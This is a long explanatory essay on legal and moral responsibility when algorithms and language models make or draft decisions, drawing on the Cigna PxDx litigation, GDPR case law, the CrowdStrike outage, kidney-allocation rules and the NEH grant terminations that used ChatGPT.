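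*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe PxDx, a system Cigna's doctors used to deny claims. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through PxDx, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. The doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases each had handled.

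ProPublica also found a record of Cigna considering in 2014 whether to add a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Until then, the company had paid for the test without review. According to estimates in a presentation, the change would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year, save roughly $2.4 million, and cause "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Whoever made that choice had far more information about its effects than the doctors who later signed the individual denials.

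Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the doctors who signed the denials would never have heard about most of their mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after he received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

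Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the company had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It said the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. When patients sued in July 2023, Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

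Cigna gave a fuller answer in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It also says the doctors could work efficiently because scientific evidence had already gone into the coverage policies. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says the denial letters told patients the reasons for the denial and how to appeal.

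This defence is stronger than it may first appear. If a policy covers a test only for five diagnoses and the bill lists a sixth, a doctor may need very little time to see the mismatch. On that view, the medical judgment went into the rule, and the signature on each case only confirms that the rule applies. But according to the plaintiffs, the insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary.

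In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California assumed for the purposes of the motion that the patients' allegations were true. Cigna argued that its process met the terms of the plans because doctors approved or denied the claims. The court replied that this reading contradicted the plans' wording, because the algorithm would be making the decision while the doctor merely "pushes the button". It reached a similar conclusion about a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The court wrote that the doctors, at 1.2 seconds a request, allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

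Cigna won on other points. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never handled their bills. Each PxDx denial generates its own letter, and these three had no such letter. Two claims went ahead, one for breach of the duties that federal law imposes on those who run employee benefit plans and one under California's unfair competition law.

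The case is still far from a verdict. Another plaintiff left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Later that month, the parties reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent everyone in their position, with written arguments on that request running until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The 1.2 seconds remain an allegation, which Cigna disputes.

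### When the law counts a person as involved

European law has dealt with the same problem more generally. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by adding a token signature. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

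The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without protection, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. A company whose output others follow almost automatically therefore cannot avoid the article just because a person elsewhere makes the final decision.

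In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that this review was little more than a symbolic act and treated the closures as automated decisions. It also applied Article 22 of the GDPR to the fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles that Ola used to allocate work. The drivers won the right to more information about how these systems had affected them.

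The UK has since put the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can specify cases by regulation. It also allows more automated decisions than the older law, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The value of that intervention will depend largely on whether the person who intervenes has the time and information to reach a different answer.

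All these tests concern a person's part in an individual case. They fit Cigna's doctors well but the hospital committee badly, because the committee approved a rule before any patient was involved. Even if a committee studied a rule for a month, every decision a computer later made under it could still be solely automated. Conversely, a doctor's real involvement in each case does not make up for a careless approval of the rule. The doctor in the Rule 27 case chose the dose, so Article 22 would probably not help a European patient, yet the doctor had no chance to correct the committee's mistake. For rules made by government, the legal scholar Bridget Dooling argues that careful review is not enough and that officials must write their own reasons.

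### Blaming the approver or whoever set the workload

Adding a human approver also adds someone to blame. Giuffrida (2019), in *Liability for AI Decision-Making*, notes that the EU's requirement of human review complicates liability because it may put another person, or that person's employer, at risk. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

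One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the command to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought the dark light meant it had closed, and much of the blame fell on them. A report that 40 of 40 changes passed can mislead a committee in a similar way. The software ran the test, but nobody had established that the test included old kidney results.

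Blaming the nearest person is sometimes justified, as an accident in Tempe, Arizona, suggests. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian there while the safety operator behind the wheel was distracted by her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed her inattention first among the causes, but it also criticised Uber's assessment of the risks, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation produces. The operator could have braked, but Uber had also given her a monotonous job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

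Others would object to Elish that whoever signs a rule is responsible for it, because other people rely on the signature. The ward doctors assumed that somebody had checked the rules behind their screens, and the vendor could assume the same when it released its drafts. An approver who can't judge a rule can refuse to approve it, and that power is the reason for having an approver. If overwork were always an excuse, an organisation could give its reviewers more than they could possibly check and then say that none of them was at fault.

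That last point is a good reason to hold somebody responsible, but not necessarily the reviewer. The organisation created the load and gained from it. Punishing the reviewer leaves the load in place for the next reviewer, who will make the same mistakes. The claim that an approver can always refuse also assumes that refusal is a real option, which it may not be for an employee whose manager counts approvals every month.

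It is fairer to ask who could have supplied each missing condition. Approvers are at fault if they had what they needed, or could have got it by asking, and signed anyway. Whoever set the workload is at fault if the approvers could not have slowed down, obtained the information or refused without being penalised. Both can be at fault, most obviously where experts see that a process is unsafe and go along with it for years without objecting.

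If the allegations about PxDx are true, most of the fault lies with Cigna, which designed a process for signing denials without opening files and tracked how many each doctor cleared. The doctors would also bear some of the fault, because they were licensed professionals whose names appeared under medical judgments they had not made. At the software company, the reviewers' load doubled because of a target set by the chief technology officer, who was better able than any reviewer to hire more reviewers or lower the target.

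The hospital committee has less of an excuse. It set its own acceptance criteria and, as far as the example shows, nobody forced it to finish in 20 minutes. It could have asked how old the kidney tests were or put off the decision for a week. The answer would change if the hospital group had instead employed one pharmacist to approve 200 changes in each eight-hour day, or one every two minutes and 24 seconds. A missed time limit in Rule 27 would then be mainly her managers' fault if she had told them the pace was too fast and they had kept the quota, but mainly hers if she had found the pace comfortable and stopped reading after the first dozen changes.

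## Responsibility for the criteria a rule had to pass

Before the committee approved Rule 27, it had already decided that an acceptable change must produce 30% fewer warnings and miss no serious overdose in a replay of 3,000 past cases. These criteria affected all 40 changes and every draft the maintenance layer produced, including any that failed the replay and never reached the committee.

One person can set the criteria and another can accept the rules. A finance director might set the 30% target and leave pharmacists to approve the changes. In the system that Mahesh and colleagues built to screen start-up founders, nobody approves individual rules, so the criteria alone determine which rules are kept. The system keeps a rule if it matches between 1% and 50% of founders, those founders succeed more often than the 9% average, and luck would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

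Even if all 30 candidate rules in a round were worthless, one or two would typically pass by luck. Mahesh and colleagues accept this because a later step weighs the surviving rules against one another. The 1% minimum (45 of 4,500 founders) guards against flukes, but it also discards every rule about a rare kind of founder, however accurate the rule is. If investors pass over such a founder, the minimum may be a better explanation than the text of any rule.

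Regulators and scholars already treat the choice of criteria as a decision in its own right. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to an AI-based medical device. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr stress that officials who use machine learning must still choose its objective function, the quantity that the algorithm is designed to maximise.

### How a rule can pass and still do harm

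The goal itself may be wrong. The hospital group presumably wanted doctors to heed the warnings that matter, and "30% fewer warnings" is only a rough substitute for that. A set of rules could reach the target by removing useful warnings that doctors found annoying.

The criteria may also leave out some harms. The committee counted only serious overdoses, so a moderate one that kept a patient in hospital for three more days would not have counted against a rule.

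These two faults can reinforce each other. A time limit on the kidney test would have made Rule 27 safer, but the rule would then have hidden fewer warnings. The Portuguese hospital often went more than two days between tests, so a two-day limit might have restored many of the warnings. The 30% target therefore favoured the version without a limit, and the replay was the only check that could have rejected it.

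### What 3,000 cases can show

Let *p* be the true proportion of cases in which the revised rules would miss a serious overdose. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 of them is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The replay is good evidence that the overall failure rate is below about 0.1%. A hospital group that handled 100,000 similar cases a year could still miss up to about 100 serious overdoses.

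Now suppose that only 12 of the 3,000 patients had rapidly failing kidneys. For them, the bound is much higher:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The replay can't rule out that the new rules fail more than one in five of these patients. If the true failure rate for the group were 10%, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no failures among the 12. A high failure rate in this group would barely change the overall rate because the group makes up only 0.4% of the sample. Even a rate of 22% would add less than 0.09 percentage points.

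Lowering the bound for this group to 1% would take 299 such patients without a failure. If the hospital group drew cases at random, it would need to replay about 75,000 of them to find that many. Searching the records for patients whose creatinine had risen sharply would be much quicker.

The 0.1% figure is too low for Rule 27, because a case tests that rule only if a warning was due and the patient's last kidney test was normal. If 200 of the 3,000 cases met those conditions, the bound for Rule 27 would be about 1.5%. The calculation also assumes that nobody fitted the rules to the test cases. If the maintenance layer ran the replay, revised the drafts that failed and ran it again, passing would be weaker evidence. The hospital group could avoid this by keeping some cases back for a final test.

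Even a large sample does not help if later patients differ from earlier ones. The laboratory might start testing kidney function less often, or the group might open a ward for sicker patients. The past cases also presumably date from when the warnings were on, and doctors may behave differently once some warnings disappear.

### One number in kidney allocation

The October 2026 study by Pollack and colleagues, from MIT, Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, shows how much can depend on a single criterion. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the US were never transplanted. The organisation handling a kidney normally offers it to patients in ranked order, and the kidney deteriorates while their hospitals refuse it. The organisation can depart from the list to place the kidney faster, but this bypasses patients with higher priority.

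Pollack and colleagues built a system that recommends which kidneys should leave the list. Its rules came from conventional machine learning on past cases, not from a language model. They estimate the probability *p* that a patient among the first 100 places on the list will get the kidney. The system then compares two possible mistakes, assigning a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list, because the kidney may go to waste, and a penalty of β to taking an easy-to-place kidney off, because that bypasses patients unnecessarily.

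The expected loss from keeping a kidney on the list is therefore 1 − *p*, and the expected loss from taking it off is β*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5 for their main analysis, which treats a possibly wasted kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the list. The threshold is then 2/3, so a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance leaves the list. If β were 1, the threshold would be 1/2 and the same kidney would stay.

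Each rule has a range of plausible acceptance rates, and the system acts on a rule only if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. With β at 0.5, the system uses the rules to decide 93.5% of the 21,574 kidneys in the test set and leaves the rest for further review. As a similar safeguard, the hospital committee could have calculated a bound for each of its 40 changes and rejected any with too few relevant cases.

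The system can settle a case incorrectly. It uses two sets of rules, and when both gave the same recommendation, that recommendation matched what had happened to the kidney 85% of the time. The figure was 57% for the 1,689 kidneys that only one of them, a decision tree, could settle. Some of these mismatches follow from the choice of β, since a low value allows unnecessary departures from the list to save more kidneys.

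The main value judgement is in β, which a person chose. A doctor who read every rule would not see it, because the rules contain only conditions such as the donor's age and creatinine level. Pollack and colleagues report results for seven values of β, and raising it from 0.1 to 9 lowers the threshold from 91% to 10%. They leave the question of what weight clinicians and organ procurement staff would choose to future work. β also penalizes every unnecessary departure from the list equally, regardless of who gains or loses a place, although earlier research found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive kidneys this way.

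The data cover 2016–2019 and 2023–2025, and the share of kidneys accepted early fell from 72% in the first period to 58% in the second. The test kidneys are a random sample from the same years, so the test can't show how the rules would perform after another such change. One rule that passed the statistical check covers only kidneys recovered in 2019 or earlier, so it will never apply to a new one.

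Pollack and colleagues then had an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 compare 113 of the rules with medical research. They did not specify search terms, which studies were eligible or how to rate the evidence. The agent selected 20 documents and developed its own criteria for judging the rules. It recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Its instructions encouraged permissive judgements and gave priority to rules that took kidneys off the list because of high creatinine. Six of the eight proposed reversals concern possible acute kidney injury, so the instructions may partly explain that result.

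One of the eight covers kidneys from younger, otherwise low-risk donors with very high creatinine. Based on 57 past kidneys of this kind, the plausible range for the rate of early acceptance was 7–32%, far below the threshold. The agent still proposed keeping such kidneys on the list, because studies of selected transplants suggest that an acute injury doesn't necessarily shorten the time a kidney lasts in the recipient. That is a reason for surgeons to accept these kidneys, but it doesn't show that they will. If surgeons keep refusing them, the change could cause kidneys it was meant to save to be wasted. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal depends on clinicians changing their behaviour.

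The paper describes the audit as exploratory and still in need of clinical validation. The audit shows that an AI system can supply criteria as well as rules. An organisation that relied on such an audit would still have chosen to let an AI system decide what evidence counted, and people could fairly ask it to justify that choice.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that had passed automatic validation but crashed more than eight million Windows computers. The faulty content worked much like a decision rule, because it specified patterns of computer activity for the software to look for on every customer's machines, but AI did not write it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes such content to the company's detection engineers and calls it "separate and distinct" from the AI in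 its software.

The fault began with a new type of content that CrowdStrike introduced in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. The software never needed the missing value during testing, because the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, including in all 12 of the fixed automated test cases. The new type passed a stress test in March, and the four items of content that CrowdStrike released in March and April worked as expected.

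In July, the company released two more, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that validated new content was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values, so it passed that one. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of the list and Windows crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on the March testing, the earlier releases and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

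More tests of the same kind would not have helped, since 12,000 cases with a wildcard in the 21st field would have passed just as 12 did. CrowdStrike has since added tests that put a specific value in each field, and it now tries every new item in the software before release. It also releases content in stages, so that a fault should appear on a few machines first. A hospital could similarly apply Rule 27 on one ward for a month while a pharmacist reads every warning it hides.

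*Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue several claims, including one for gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. She noted Delta's allegation that a test "on one computer" would have revealed the error.

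Her ruling only allowed the claims to proceed, and Delta still has to prove them. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that the judge would reject the case or limit damages to single-digit millions of dollars. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that the parties were still exchanging evidence in discovery.

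Who bears other parts of the loss has depended on matters unrelated to the quality of the tests. A federal court dismissed a lawsuit by air passengers in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). An appeal court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. United Airlines says all but one of its insurers paid its claims, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of the kind Delta wants, and he thought negligence would be hard to prove.

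### Whether criteria-setters answer for what they left out

The people who set the criteria can reasonably say that no test covers everything. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient produce more than a million combinations, so 3,000 cases leave nearly all of them untested. After an injury, the group missing from the test looks obvious, but the committee would have had to pick it out beforehand from many others that never caused trouble. Blaming committees for every omission might also discourage them from writing criteria down, since a hospital that had never required "no missed serious overdose" would not have to explain why its rule failed to meet that standard.

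They can also point out that they set the criteria before Rule 27 existed, so they could not have known that any change would depend on an old kidney test. People who set criteria have to think about rules that nobody has written yet, without the specific wording that an approver can check for weaknesses.

But setters don't need to predict the rule if they can predict who is at risk. This committee was revising warnings about dangerous doses, and kidney failure is a well-known reason why a normal dose becomes dangerous. The Portuguese study suggests that the group isn't tiny. In that study, 728 admissions, about 4% of the total, had a large rise in creatinine but widely spaced tests. The same share of 3,000 cases would be about 126. These patients are not exactly the group that Rule 27 endangers, but a count of 12 should have led somebody to ask how the hospital group had chosen its cases.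 The committee could also have required a separate test of each change on the patients it was most likely to harm.

The time and resources a further test requires also matter. The hospital group already had the records, and searching them and running a second replay might have taken a few days. If Delta is right, CrowdStrike needed only one computer for its test. The case against setters is weaker when the missing patients are so rare that finding 299 of them would take years. Even then, the setters could exempt those patients from the new rule and leave the old warning in place for them.

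Responsibility also depends on who could have known about the missing group. The committee could have consulted the hospital group's own kidney specialists. The vendor knew less about the patients, but it might have known that its product tends to leave out conditions the tests don't require, or it might have seen the same fault at another hospital. If so, it should have warned its customers. The model developer probably didn't know about the patients or the tests.

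CrowdStrike had almost all the relevant knowledge. A customer had no practical way to discover that the software supplied 20 values instead of 21. CrowdStrike has since let customers choose when and where to install these updates. A customer that now installs them everywhere at once will find it harder to blame CrowdStrike entirely if another update fails.

On these grounds, the hospital committee should answer for its criteria as well as for its hurried approval. It could have foreseen the danger to patients with failing kidneys, the extra test was cheap, and the expertise was available within the hospital group. Besides overlooking these patients, the committee made its position worse by setting the 30% target, which a rule could meet more easily by ignoring them.

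The answer would be different if the vendor had supplied the 3,000-case replay as a standard part of its product and told the hospital group that rules that passed it were safe to use. The vendor would then have set the most important criterion, and a committee's approval of every change would no longer be a sufficient defense on its own.

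## Whether a government rule drafted by AI is legally valid

The hospital group can change its own alerts whenever it likes, but a government agency has less freedom because its rules bind people who never agreed to them. In the United States, a court can annul a federal regulation if the agency lacked the power to make it or made it in the wrong way. The challenger does not have to prove that an official was careless. The main statute on how agencies make rules dates from 1946 and does not mention language models, so lawyers have had to work out from its general tests whether an AI system may write a regulation.

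### How US law tests a regulation

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The president can tell an agency how to use those powers but cannot add to them by executive order. When Congress gives an agency the power to make rules, it must also supply what courts call an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. That principle can be very broad, such as an instruction to protect public health.

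The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules. For most binding regulations, the agency must publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, and consider the comments before issuing a final rule, a process called notice and comment. The agency must respond to the significant comments and give its reasons in a preamble, which is often far longer than the rule itself. Important drafts also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews them before publication.

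Someone affected by the rule can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual description of this test comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. An agency fails the test if it overlooks an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is simply implausible. The rule does not have to be the best one available. In *State Farm*, the Transportation Department had withdrawn a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because manufacturers planned to meet it with belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court found the withdrawal arbitrary, partly because the department had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*, an agency needs proper reasons to repeal a regulation, just as it does to make one.

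A judge looks at the reasons the agency gave at the time and at the record of what its officials considered. Reasons that the government's lawyers think of later do not count, even if they are better.

Suppose a federal health agency with the power to set standards for hospital software imposed Rule 27 on every hospital in the country. During the comment period, a kidney specialist might well have asked how old the "last kidney test" could be. If the agency ignored the comment, a court could strike down the rule because the agency had overlooked an important aspect of the problem. The same argument would apply whether a pharmacist or a language model had left out the time limit.

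### What federal agencies have tried

In December 2025, according to ProPublica, more than 100 Transportation Department employees attended a demonstration of Google's Gemini as a drafting tool. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The presenter typed in keywords for a topic that someone in the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one staff member remembered that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself.

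At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration.

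Neither target is unlawful in itself. An agency can draft as fast as it likes if it then does the work the APA requires, and the public comment period would come after the 30 days. The danger is that the department will produce more drafts than its staff can judge. At 20 minutes per draft, one employee could produce 24 in an eight-hour day. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

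In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency should use no more AI output than its staff can properly review, and should not use a language model at all where checking the result would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a draft is consistent with one court ruling, but would find it much harder to check that the draft is consistent with all of them.

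In July 2025, The Washington Post obtained a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Trump set up in January 2025. The presentation proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, with 93% less human labour. Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* notes that lawyers were to spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* found an allowance of 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or 100 seconds for 10,000 comments.

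DOGE had already tried its tool at the housing department, where, according to the presentation, it made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks. An employee there told the Post that the tool had misread the law several times. In August 2025, WIRED described SweetREX, a tool that DOGE staff at the same department had built mainly on Google's models and wanted other agencies to use. It was named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been an undergraduate.

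SweetREX flags provisions that no statute requires, so that agencies can consider repealing them. This is a weak criterion for repeal because Congress often lets an agency decide how to reach a goal, so no statute may specifically require a good safety standard. Under *State Farm*, an agency that repeals such a standard still has to explain why the public is better off without it. Even if the tool is always right about what statutes require, the agency may still lack a lawful reason to repeal a provision it flags.

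DOGE had forecast a wave of repeals for autumn 2025, but the repeals had not reached the White House reviewers when Ascher and Lewis wrote in early 2026. Other projects have gone ahead. Ascher reports that by April the Treasury had disclosed a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents, and that several agencies were developing tools to sort public comments. The Environmental Protection Agency says people still supervise its comment processing.

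No court appears to have ruled on whether a federal regulation is invalid because a language model drafted it. Part of the reason may be that outsiders seldom know when a model has drafted a rule. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel point to an executive order from Trump's first term that directs agencies to disclose relevant information about their use of AI. Yet the public learned about the aviation rule from an employee who spoke to a reporter.

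### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The closest ruling so far concerns grants. In April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) held on 7 May that the terminations were unlawful.

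Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process. Neither had experience administering grants. NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects, which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start its answer with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

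ChatGPT answered yes to a new edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes to the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, and to a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. The government ended 1,057 grants with a DEI label. It ended the others because they dated from the Biden administration.

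The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale had no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the NEH.

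McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Authority.** Congress gave power over NEH grants to its chairperson and gave none to DOGE. McMahon called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf".
- **Free speech.** The First Amendment bars the government from withdrawing grants for private scholarship because it dislikes the viewpoint, or because it associates the grants with a political opponent.
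- **Equal protection.** The government used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal", and many of ChatGPT's rationales rested only on the group that a project was about.

McMahon did not decide the claims under the APA, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether a district court could hear them in a dispute over grants. The ruling therefore does not settle whether relying on ChatGPT in this way was arbitrary and capricious.

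The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh "undertook any meaningful review" of whether the rationales made sense. Fox called the answers an intermediary step, but the government could not name one case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept the grant. McMahon compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files invented case citations and blames the software.

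### What the ruling means for a general rule

In the NEH case, ChatGPT sorted individual grants but did not write a general rule. People had made the policy of ending any grant related to DEI, which was the closest thing to a decision rule.

The reasoning about attribution probably applies more strongly to a regulation, because an agency publishes a regulation as its own text. An agency that issued Rule 27 could hardly disown the missing time limit by saying that Gemini had omitted it. But McMahon's use of the word "here" ties her reasoning to the facts of that case. The DOGE employees had put the unlawful criterion into the prompt themselves, and Fox testified that he agreed with some of ChatGPT's most troubling answers.

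A harder case would be an agency that asked an AI system for a neutral rule to detect benefit fraud and received one with a condition that mainly flagged members of one religion. The rule would still be the agency's, but if its wording was neutral, a constitutional claim of discrimination would normally require proof of a discriminatory purpose. The NEH ruling does not settle how to prove purpose when no official thought of the condition.

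The NEH ruling on authority applies only partly to rules drafted by AI. A regulation is invalid if the official whom Congress empowered merely signs someone else's decision. In the NEH case, two other people had taken over McDonald's decision, so the ruling does not establish that an agency head who freely chose to follow a language model would also have given the decision away. But it does make an agency's position precarious if its head cannot refuse a draft or explain it. McDonald claimed that he had made the final decision, and McMahon disbelieved him partly because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and ended others.

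The case also shows how much depends on the record. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and wrongly said they were the complete record. It handed over about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to add to the record, and these revealed the prompts and the keyword searches. The record is supposed to include whatever the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, so there is a good argument that it should include the prompts behind an AI-drafted regulation. However, agencies can often withhold internal drafts as privileged. Without the prompts, a judge might read a fluent preamble and not know how the agency arrived at it.

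McMahon's ruling is a trial court decision, so other courts need not follow it. Any appeal would go to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which could narrow the reasoning about ChatGPT or uphold the result on the question of authority alone.

### Whether it is enough for people to set the goal

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and Lehr made an influential case for letting agencies use machine learning. They considered the objection that Congress had given its power to an agency and not to a machine. They answered that officials have to choose the algorithm's objective function and state it mathematically, which makes it a far more exact instruction than the loose principles that courts accept from Congress. Courts distrust handing public power to private companies partly because a company may use it for its own benefit, but Coglianese and Lehr argued that an algorithm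 has no such interests. They also thought that an agency could meet its duty to give reasons by explaining the goal it had chosen, the data it had used and the tests that showed the algorithm worked.

The kidney-allocation system that Pollack and colleagues built fits this argument well. A person chose β, the penalty for taking a kidney off the list unnecessarily, and the threshold for every kidney followed from it. An agency could publish β, take comments on it and defend it in court. The argument is weaker when a statute tells an agency to balance aims that nobody has put on a common scale, such as safety, cost and fairness. Choosing a number like β is then most of the decision, and the agency must justify that number as well as the algorithm.

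The argument does not fit general language models well, because an official who types a request into Gemini has not set its objective function. Google trained the model for purposes that have little to do with aviation safety. In a maintenance layer, the acceptance criteria could take the place of the objective function, but only if they are good enough to reject a bad draft. The hospital committee's criteria, for example, did not reject Rule 27.

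Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* similarly distinguishes validated tools from general models. Coglianese thinks an agency may rely on a well-trained and validated tool, in theory even to help make policy, and that deliberately refusing to use a tool that had proved better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary. General models, however, give confident answers to questions they have no sound basis for answering. ChatGPT, for example, will readily recommend cutting the national ozone standard from 70 parts per billion to 60. The head of the EPA could not lawfully adopt that figure on ChatGPT's recommendation alone, because the agency would still have to review the health evidence, compare alternative standards and explain its choice.

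Coglianese reasons that nobody can validate such an answer by counting how often the model is right, because the EPA sets basically one national standard for each pollutant, which leaves no series of similar decisions to test. An agency therefore has to do much the same analysis it would have done without AI.

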